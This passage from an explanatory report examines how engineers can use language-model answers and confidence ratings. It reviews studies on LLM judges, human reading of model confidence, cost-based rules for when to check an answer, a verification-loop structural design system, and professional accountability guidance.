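Part of the poor result comes from the formula, though. Choi and colleagues' correction uses the human checks only to measure the judge, and ignores what they show directly about the model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that another method, prediction-powered inference, is more precise. People check a random sample that the judge has also assessed, and the team subtracts the judge's average bias on that sample from its acceptance rate on all the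 other answers. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With a very large number of verdicts, it multiplies the value of each human check by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the judge in the table, ρ² is 0.36, so 200 human checks would be worth about 312. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, the same judge would take about 306 human checks to match 200 direct ones. The 6-in-56 result therefore understates what a judge can contribute.

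*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the tested model's answers, no unbiased method can save more than half of the human checks. The savings in its experiments were usually smaller. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and calls one below 0.2 too poor to use. For Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, ρ² is just under 0.2. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human checks before it corrects a judge.

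The ceiling doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. Once an engineer has looked up the correct limit, a model only has to decide whether "0.25 GPa" matches "250 MPa", which is much less error-prone than deciding from memory whether the limit is right. A judge may also do well on some kinds of question and badly on others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that varying the share of human checks by category saves the most in that situation. If a judge can reliably recalculate a beam deflection but can't recall clause limits, the engineers should use most of their checks on the clause limits.

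## How people read a model's confidence

Well-calibrated confidence prevents errors only if the reader acts on it. An engineer who accepts answers rated 60% as readily as those rated 95% gains nothing from the ratings. Most users see only fluent prose, with no figure, and have to guess from the wording whether the answer is right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty in their wording, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

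### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. In the study, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. The models' confidence came from their token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

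In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the models were instructed to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so the "matched wording" results below are a simulation.

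| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, readers of default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but people who read the default explanations did so only slightly better than chance, as measured by AUROC.

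The readers' ECE is harder to interpret because the researchers chose more difficult questions than usual to get an even spread of model confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right, compared with 63% of the full set, and GPT-4o mini got 63% right, compared with 85%. A reader who expected the usual accuracy would look overconfident.

The gain from matched wording also comes partly from tuning. Steyvers and colleagues chose the confidence thresholds separating "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best scores on the same data. Across all the thresholds they tried, the ECE for GPT-3.5's readers averaged 0.203, which is still better than 0.264, but the improvement is about half as large as with the chosen thresholds.

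Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at judging whether answers were correct. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and its statements of certainty without reasons 9. Readers' confidence rose with each step in length. Across the three models, however, their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. Asking for a fuller justification may therefore make an engineer more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it is right.

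Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity as the quantity two carts share after they collide and stick together. But when told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it ended by recommending linear momentum. Putting the confidence on a separate line would avoid this problem.

Judging the model's answers more accurately did not help people make better final decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave their own final answer and chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most had no specialist knowledge and nowhere to look things up. An engineer with the design code at hand can check an answer when warned that it may be wrong.

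### Engineering students judging worked solutions

In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave four short solutions by GPT-5.1, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism, to 38 engineering students from one university who had studied these subjects. The students judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence on a three-point scale.

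| Solution | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. By the paper's own counts, then, they were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, although one passage says the opposite. Their confidence did not track their success, as most ratings were high whether the judgement was right or wrong, including several from students who had accepted a wrong solution.

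The students caught errors that repeated sampling would probably have missed, because both wrong solutions came from questions where GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong option in most of 100 attempts.

Scores were lower among students who used AI more often, with a correlation of −0.36. Deutsch and Oca interpret this as a sign that frequent users are worse at detecting errors. However, the score counted all four solutions, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes, students rejected a correct solution. Frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting, but four questions are too few to tell.

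The test also encouraged suspicion. Half the solutions were wrong, and the students had to rate their ability to spot AI errors before they saw any. If they judged 1,000 solutions, 900 of them right, and made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, they would accept about 718, only 8 of them wrong, but would also reject 190 right ones. In daily work, with fewer AI errors and no warning, they would probably reject fewer right solutions and miss more wrong ones.

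### A probability or an explanation?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how often people recover from an AI's error by rejecting its wrong answer and choosing the right one. Students with science or engineering backgrounds solved ten visual puzzles, each with a missing panel. The AI's suggestion was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. The 20 students given a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the errors, compared with 37.5% for the 20 given a probability for each option.

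These percentages correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80 chances. The test across all four groups with AI help was not significant at the usual .05 level (p = .055), although the difference looks large. Because the groups also had different AIs, even a significant result would not have shown that the probabilities themselves made the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a specialised network for such puzzles, produced the probabilities.

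The order reversed when 80 students answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations, and was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when model was right | Recovered when model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
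| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than students who saw any other format. The result for recovery is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake. Students in the other three groups would have scored higher if they had accepted every answer from the model, which scored 60% on its own.

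One likely reason for the reversal is that DCNet often spread its probability over several options, while ChatGPT-5 frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The explanations also differed in how easily a reader could check them. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, but a verbal description of a visual pattern is hard to match to the picture. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported that they could spot errors when an explanation did not fit the evidence beside it. An engineer can check a calculation in the same way, but may have nothing to check a clause limit against when the model recalls it from memory.

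Explanations can also raise people's confidence without raising their accuracy. In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer to a visual puzzle first and an explanation afterwards. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made them more confident.

Students who saw the AI's probabilities for the puzzles were right 60.5% of the time. A simple rule would have been right 69.5% of the time. It takes the AI's answer when the top option leads the second by a wide enough margin, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated the rule's accuracy afterwards from the same responses, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

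### Accuracy overall and on similar cases

A team could instead tell its engineers how often the model has been right before. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of this with 272 people. Each person guessed 40 times whether someone earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, job and education, and learned after each guess whether it was correct. The AI was a random forest, a standard statistical model, and was right 80% of the time.

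| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |

Showing people the model's overall accuracy did not significantly improve their decisions compared with no AI, but showing its accuracy on similar cases did. The overall figure is the same for every prediction, so it can't show which ones to doubt. The ordinary confidence score worked at least as well as accuracy on similar cases, though the one-point difference between them is too small to matter. Each led to only between one and two more correct decisions out of 40.

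Both figures also made people more likely to follow some wrong predictions. The researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that four of the AI's eight wrong predictions came with a misleadingly high figure. For those four, the odds of following the AI were 1.9 times as high when people saw its accuracy on similar cases, and 2.8 times as high when they saw its confidence score, as when they saw only the prediction. When the figure was suitably low, the odds were 45% and 39% lower, respectively. The two formats did not differ significantly from each other in either situation.

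*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) is a later article for physicians by some of the same researchers. Its abstract reports a benefit from showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases but omits the gain from showing confidence scores. It also describes the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original study, however, people were more likely to follow such advice when they saw that figure than when they saw none.

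An engineering team could do the equivalent by putting a line such as "right on 71% of past questions about standards" next to the answer, using results from its own checks. No one in this study used a language model, so the benefit for technical questions is only a reasonable guess.

### What "85% confident" means to a reader

Even when a model's confidence is shown as a number, users may not interpret it as its designers intended. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

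They then showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer each. In one version, the question asked for the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 N, and the chatbot gave either the right answer, 2 m/s², or the wrong one, 8 m/s². Across all topics and designs, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. In the percentage design, high meant 85% and low meant 30%. People who believed the low-confidence markings should have rated those answers well below the midpoint of 3. However, the participants saw only a screenshot and had nothing at stake.

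*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibrating a displayed probability changes what people do with it. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people decided on loans. Calibration alone did not make decisions follow the forecasts more closely. However, there was little error to correct, since the ECE before calibration was only 0.09 for rain and 0.06 for loans. Correcting a language model that is overconfident by 30 percentage points would change the displayed figures far more.

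Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when the researchers also adjusted for how people perceive probabilities. They used a formula from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks:

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71

By this formula, people perceive 90% as 79% and 10% as 17%. The adjusted display therefore shows about 90% when the true chance is 79%. That may suit someone deciding whether to move a picnic, but an engineer who took the 90% literally and planned for 10 errors in 100 answers would get about 21.

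People can learn to correct misleading confidence figures themselves if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people use only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether it was right, and showed them the result after every trial. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 trials to 87% in the last ten. Their judgements fitted the same kind of curve as Platt scaling, with one number for their general trust in the AI and another for the weight they gave to differences in its confidence. They adjusted both over the trials. When higher confidence meant lower accuracy, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

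The experiment made learning unusually easy. The confidences for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, giving an AUROC above 0.99, while many language models score between 0.6 and 0.8. Engineers also rarely find out immediately that an answer was wrong. They may discover an outdated clause limit months later, at a design review, if they discover it at all.

### Practising engineers

Few experiments have tested how practising engineers respond to a model's confidence, and none of the experiments above did. Most evidence about working engineers comes from surveys. Murray et al. (2025) asked 86 of them about ChatGPT, but a survey can't measure how many errors they would catch. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most software engineers rejected deploying model-written code without review, though they increasingly turned to models first for information.

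People can say they trust a model less without relying on it much less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in a model's answer about research papers. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less, but they did not rely on it significantly less.

Experiments in related professions suggest that people can take more care when a model reports low confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that when AI confidence in a breast cancer diagnosis was low, people trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer. High confidence raised trust slightly. In engineering design, *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) cites research in which designers' self-confidence strongly affected their trust in AI and whether they adopted its guidance.

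In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were no better than other participants at judging the model's answers. The participants were not professionals, so a bridge engineer may well be better at judging answers about bridges.

A team can measure how often its engineers catch wrong answers by mixing answers it knows to be wrong into those they normally review. If they catch 15 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for their detection rate runs from 53% to 89%, so the test needs more than a few planted errors. The team has to remove any planted errors that the engineers miss before anyone uses the answers.

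## When an answer can be used in engineering work

Even an engineer who interprets a model's confidence correctly has to decide what to do with an answer that is 95% likely to be right. That decision depends on how much work it would take to check the answer and how serious a mistake would be, and the model's confidence doesn't measure either.

### The cost of a check and the cost of an error

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, c the cost of checking it, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Using the answer unchecked costs (1 − p)L on average, and checking it costs c. Skipping the check is cheaper when

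(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as 1 − p < c/L

If a check takes $100 of an engineer's time and an undetected error leads to $20,000 of redesign, c/L is 0.005. To be used without the check, the answer must be at least 99.5% likely to be right. At 95%, skipping the check saves $100 but adds an average loss of $1,000.

The table keeps the cost of a check at $100 and varies the loss. The last column gives the number of random checks a team would need, with no errors found, to show with 95% confidence that the model meets the requirement.

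| Use of the answer | Loss from an error | Accuracy needed to skip the check | Error-free checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea in a brainstorm | $50 | None | None |
| Preliminary sizing | $2,000 | 95% | 59 |
| Value in a final design | $20,000 | 99.5% | 598 |
| Safety-critical value | $10 million | 99.999% | About 300,000 |

In the brainstorm, checking an answer costs more than an error would, so even a poor answer can go on the list. No team will make the 300,000 checks needed to show by sampling that the safety-critical value can safely go unchecked. Money is also a poor measure of an injury, and a law or design code may require the check whatever it costs.

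The probability in the rule is the measured accuracy of similar answers, which can be far below the stated confidence. In the telecom study, answers in the best top tier were right 78% of the time, so skipping a $100 check pays only if an error costs less than about $450. Claude Fable 5's answers with a confidence of 90 or more were right 95% of the time in one test, which would raise the limit to $2,000.

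A team also has to apply the rule separately at each level of confidence, because the average can meet the requirement even when one group of answers doesn't. Suppose 900 answers are each 99.9% likely to be right and another 100 are each 97% likely. The average is 99.6%, above the required 99.5%, but checking the 100 weaker answers would cost $10,000 and save about $60,000 by preventing about three errors.

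The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, it prevents an average loss of d(1 − p)L, and skipping it pays when

1 − p < c/(dL)

If a check finds only half the errors, the required accuracy falls from 99.5% to 99% because the check is worth less, not because the answers are safer. An answer that is 95% likely to be right still carries an average loss of $500 after such a check, so a better check would probably be worth paying for.

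To apply the rule, the team must also know L, which is difficult when a few errors cause most of the loss. If 99 in 100 undetected errors cost $2,000 each and the other costs $1.8 million, the average is about $20,000. A team that has seen only the ordinary errors would put L at $2,000 and accept answers at 95%, when it should require 99.5%.

### Ten steps in a row

A design result usually depends on a series of answers, such as the loads, their combination, the material strength and the section properties. If a calculation has ten steps, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, then

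P(all ten steps are right) = 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

Four in ten calculations would contain at least one error. For a calculation to be 99.5% reliable, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

Errors in real calculations are rarely independent. If the model misreads a drawing, several steps may go wrong together, so for the same error rate per step, fewer calculations contain errors. With ten steps and a 5% error rate at each, the share of calculations that are entirely right ranges from 50%, if no calculation has more than one error, to 95%, if the same calculations go wrong at every step. Some errors also do no harm, such as a load that is slightly too high.

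Reliability also depends on where the check is made. A check after every step that finds and corrects 90% of the errors would make each step 99.5% reliable and the whole calculation 95% reliable. A single check that corrects 90% of wrong final results would raise reliability slightly more, to 96%, with a tenth as many checks. In practice, a final check often catches a smaller share of errors. For example, a missing load can produce a deflection that looks reasonable. Even when someone suspects an error, they still have to find it.

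The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, UK guidance on using language models in structural work, advises engineers to ask for one aspect of a design at a time, such as the moment resistance of a beam. This lets the engineer see each step, although the number of steps that can go wrong stays the same.

### From exam questions to project questions

A team can use a published accuracy figure in the cost rule only if that figure also holds for the questions that come up on projects. Qiu and colleagues' October 2026 study of Hong Kong's fire safety code is a useful test of this because the same models answered both multiple-choice and open questions about the code. The table shows the five model versions whose answers to the open questions were rated by experts.

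| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named | Multiple choice, place not named | Open answers, accuracy out of 100 | Open answers, clarity out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 81% | 66 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 89% | 86% | 64 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 86% | 62 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 79% | 58 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 73% | 57 | 67 |

The published examples suggest why open questions were harder. One multiple-choice question concerns an office tenant who wants to route an escape path through a locked storage room containing paper and solvents. A reader could choose the right option, to avoid rooms with a high fire load, from general knowledge of fire safety. An open question asks whether the main exit door of a restaurant with 80 patrons may swing inwards. The reference answer depends on a specific rule that a door serving more than 30 people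 must open in the direction of escape.

The experts gave partial credit, so subtracting one column from another would be meaningless. An average of 60 could mean that every answer left out something critical, which scores 60 on the scale, or that six in ten answers were perfect and the rest were fundamentally wrong. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had major problems, so an engineer could probably have used fewer than half of them as written.

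The experts' ratings have weaknesses too. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed strongly about the answers, and agreement on the rest was only moderate. Some raters became more sceptical, and often gave lower scores, once they knew that AI had written the text. Even the Buildings Department, which publishes the code, may interpret a provision in different ways. A project will include some of these disputed questions, and looking up the clause may not settle them.

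All five models scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, so clear answers were not necessarily correct. Automatic measures of how closely an answer's wording matched the reference had no significant correlation with the experts' accuracy ratings. A team therefore can't replace expert checks with these measures.

Leaving Hong Kong out of the prompt lowered the average multiple-choice score of the eight commercial model versions from 84.8% to 82.4%. Grok-4 fell from 90% to 84%, or from 40 wrong answers out of 400 to 65, while Qwen Plus improved by about two points. The loss could be larger on open questions, where a model is free to give another country's limit, but Qiu and colleagues did not test this because they named Hong Kong in every open question. An engineer can avoid this problem by stating the country and the edition of the code in the prompt.

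The study didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether the models became less sure when the prompt left out the location. They might not have, since a model could reasonably be sure of a limit that is correct under another country's code.

### A confidence threshold or a check on everything that matters

A team can accept answers above a confidence threshold and check only the rest. The best argument for this is that checking time is limited. An engineer who has to check 1,000 answers may only glance at each one, but could check 200 properly. The team can also test the threshold on questions with known answers, as Hou and colleagues did for their telecom system.

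Checking only the less certain answers can save a lot of money if the probabilities are right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are each 99.8% likely to be right and the other 200 are each 90% likely, with the costs from the first example. Checking all 1,000 costs $100,000. Checking only the 200 costs $20,000 and leaves an average of 1.6 errors, which cost $32,000, for a total of $52,000.

The argument against a threshold is that small mistakes in the probabilities are expensive. If the 800 answers are really 98% likely to be right, they contain 16 errors, and the total rises to $340,000. The team would have risked an extra $240,000 to save $48,000. Confidence is also least useful for errors that a model repeats, such as a limit from a superseded code. A model update can also invalidate a tested threshold.

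The alternative is to verify every answer with real consequences by calculation, simulation or reading the source clause. These checks don't depend on the model's calibration, and they leave evidence that another engineer can inspect. However, they add cost, and "verified" may come to mean that someone only glanced at the answer.

The cost rule favours checking an answer whenever a good check is cheap. If software can check a decision for five cents and an error would cost $20,000, skipping the check saves money on average only when the chance of error is below 1 in 400,000. A confidence threshold is more useful when checks are expensive and errors are cheap, as when a team sorts hundreds of old reports to decide which to read first.

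### A structural design system that checks its own proposals

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, built a system around external checks. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns a written request into a design, including the dimensions, materials and loads.
2. A finite-element program, which divides a structure into small parts to calculate its behaviour, works out the stresses and deflections.
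3. A separate program compares the results with code limits, such as a maximum deflection of span/250 for a simply supported beam.
4. If the design fails, the model receives a list of the violations and their size, and changes the design. This can repeat up to ten times.
5. Once the design passes, the system scores it for safety, economy and other qualities, and may ask the model for improved versions, which it analyses again.

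Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 beams, trusses and frames, mostly with DeepSeek V4 as the model. Without the feedback, 56.8% of the designs met the code, whether they came from a single prompt, one model with access to the tools, or five cooperating agents, so adding agents alone didn't help. With the feedback, 98.6% of 440 runs met the code. Removing only the repair step lowered compliance from 100% to 71% on nine of the cases.

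About six runs produced designs that didn't meet the code. All were frames with an unsuitable basic layout, which the system couldn't fix because it could change the size of the members but not their arrangement. It marked these designs as failed and listed the violations, so an engineer would know to step in, whereas a chatbot that states a wrong limit with 95% confidence gives no such warning.

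However, the program that guided the repairs also checked the designs for compliance, so the 98.6% is the share of designs that passed the system's own checks. To apply the cost rule, a team needs to know how many of those designs were wrong, which the study didn't measure. Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

The finite-element program's results were within 1% of exact solutions for simple beams and within 2% to 3% of a separate commercial program's results for more complex structures. But the answer would still be wrong if the system misread a span or load, so it shows the user a drawing to confirm before it starts the analysis. In the automated tests, a script handled the steps that need a user, so the results don't show how often a person would notice such a mistake.

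The code limits have a similar weakness. If a programmer enters an outdated limit, every design that passes has met the wrong requirement. The system's library holds two Chinese standards, one for concrete and one for steel, and Luo and colleagues have not yet added a way to manage different editions of them.

The system also used about 6% less material, and the average minimum safety factor fell from 10.4 to 6.7. That removes waste, but spare strength can protect against errors the checker doesn't test for. All 44 cases were flat structures with simple elastic behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would handle a complex building. The paper's descriptions of some test beams also conflict with their results. It lists eight simply supported beams as undersized at the start, yet all of them passed without repair, and nine continuous beams as initially compliant, yet four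 of them failed. This casts doubt on its estimates of how much each stage contributed, but not on the overall rise in compliance.

The check was cheap, with each design taking about two minutes and costing roughly 0.05 yuan (less than one US cent) in model fees. Changing the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference on five of the cases. Five cases are too few to show that the choice of model never matters, but the result is consistent with the external check producing most of the gain.

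### Who answers for the result

Professional bodies hold the engineer responsible for AI-assisted work. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer. NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, adopted a statement in 2025 that requires independent checks of AI output before anyone implements it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the NCEES statement to licensees in January 2026, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, and noted that the statement was not part of Idaho law.

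*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a hypothetical case analyzed by the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes an engineer who uses AI to draft a report on groundwater contamination and to prepare design documents for the same site. The engineer checks the report thoroughly against professional journals but gives the design only a cursory review. The client then finds misaligned dimensions in the design, which also lacks safety features required by local regulations.

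NSPE's ethics board accepted how the engineer checked the report, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and omitting citations. It found no ethical fault in using AI for the design, but faulted the engineer for sealing the documents without keeping "responsible charge" of the work. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement from conception to completion, and reviewing finished documents without involvement in the design isn't enough.

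That standard is stricter than either approach in the previous section. An engineer who seals a design must check all of it, including any answer a model gave with 99% confidence. Even a thorough check at the end may not be enough if the engineer had no part in setting the constraints and making the decisions. NSPE was preparing further guidance in October 2026, according to the notice for its webinar *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026). In a separate position statement, NSPE argues that people who develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should also meet engineering licensure standards.

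The Institution of Structural Engineers advises engineers to keep the design code at hand and confirm that any equation a model supplies is in it. It also states that language models "cannot currently be relied upon as independent checkers". For the more demanding categories of check on UK road structures, the checker shouldn't use the same model as the designer, or a tool built on it. Even a different model may make many of the same errors.

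Some of this guidance is out of date. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises against letting models calculate at all, citing a June 2025 answer from GPT-4 about its own arithmetic. Newer models are nearly perfect on well-defined student physics problems. The better reason to check their calculations now is that projects rarely supply well-defined problems, so a model may choose the wrong load or support condition. The Institution's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* also points out that many jurisdictions require "competent persons" to carry out design. A firm that hands design to AI may not meet that legal requirement, even if the model's arithmetic is accurate.

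Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026), in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written for the federation Engineers Europe, come closest to a practical rule for deciding how much to check. They set the level of control by what the output affects:

| Risk | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Formatting text or summarising non-critical information | Basic review |
| Medium | Preliminary analysis or a draft technical summary | Review by a competent engineer, with cross-checks against data, calculations or standards |
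| High | Design decisions, safety-critical elements or formal sign-off | Formal verification and validation, traceable sources and independent review |

These levels correspond to L in the cost rule. They don't depend on the model's confidence, and none of the statements described here sets a confidence threshold above which an engineer may skip the check. Confidence can still help an engineer decide which answers to examine first or most closely, as long as every answer gets the control its risk requires.

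Other professions in the building industry have taken similar positions. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* describes a standard for surveyors, in force since March 2026, that applies when an AI output has a material impact on the service. CIBSE, the UK institution for building services engineers, has published a statement that it says reinforces professional accountability and human judgement.

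### A clause, a calculation and a broken shaft

The rule leads to different decisions for three questions that an engineer might ask in one week. The costs below are assumptions for illustration.

| Question | Check | Cost of check | Loss from an error | Skip only if chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection limit in a design code | Read the clause | $25 | $20,000 | 0.125% |
| Deflection of a beam, preliminary | Recalculate | $10 | $500 | 2% |
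| Deflection of a beam, final | Recalculate | $10 | $20,000 | 0.05% |
| Cause of a broken pump shaft | Laboratory examination | $3,000 | $60,000 | 5% |

In the code clause example, the model gives a limit with 97% confidence, but the team's records show that it gets only 85% of clause questions right. Using the limit unchecked would cost $3,000 on average, while reading the clause costs $25. Even if the 97% were accurate, the average loss would be $600, so the engineer should open the code. Asking the model for the clause number can save time, but the engineer still has to confirm the edition, the country and any exceptions. If the limit isn't in the clause, the engineer should discard the answer, however often the model repeats it.

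**The hand calculation.** A simply supported steel beam spans 6 m and carries 10 kN per metre. Its elastic modulus E is 210 GPa and its second moment of area I, which measures the section's resistance to bending, is 8,000 cm⁴. With w for the load per metre and s for the span, the deflection at the middle is

5ws⁴/(384EI) = 10 mm

The model also gets 10 mm. Suppose it is right on 99% of such calculations. For preliminary sizing, the average loss from using its figure unchecked is $5, less than the $10 cost of a check, so the engineer can use the figure and mark it as unchecked. For the final design, the average loss is $200, so the engineer should recalculate.

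How far the answer is from the limit also matters. At span/250, the beam may deflect 24 mm, so it would wrongly pass only if the model's answer were less than half the true deflection. A slip in the last digit could change the result if the answer were 23 mm, but not here. A missing load or the wrong section could cause a large enough error. The engineer should therefore take the inputs for the recalculation from the drawings, since copying them from the model's answer would repeat any mistake in them.

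**The failure diagnosis.** A pump shaft has broken, and the model gives an 80% chance that misalignment between the pump and the motor caused it. No clause contains the answer, and few teams have enough similar failures on record to test whether 80% is accurate. If the 80% is accurate, repairing the alignment and restarting the pump without further investigation would cost $12,000 on average, four times the price of a laboratory examination.

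A cheaper test may come first. Suppose that an alignment measurement gives the correct indication 90% of the time, whether or not misalignment was the cause. If it indicates misalignment, the probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97%

This is above the required 95%, so the team could skip the laboratory if cost were the only consideration. If the measurement shows good alignment, the probability falls to 31%, and the team should look for another cause.

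The result still depends on the model's 80% figure. If the true figure was 50%, a measurement that indicates misalignment raises the probability only to 90%, and the laboratory examination is worth its cost. The team can't tell which figure is right, so it should use the model's diagnosis to choose the first measurement, then pay for the examination before restarting the pump.
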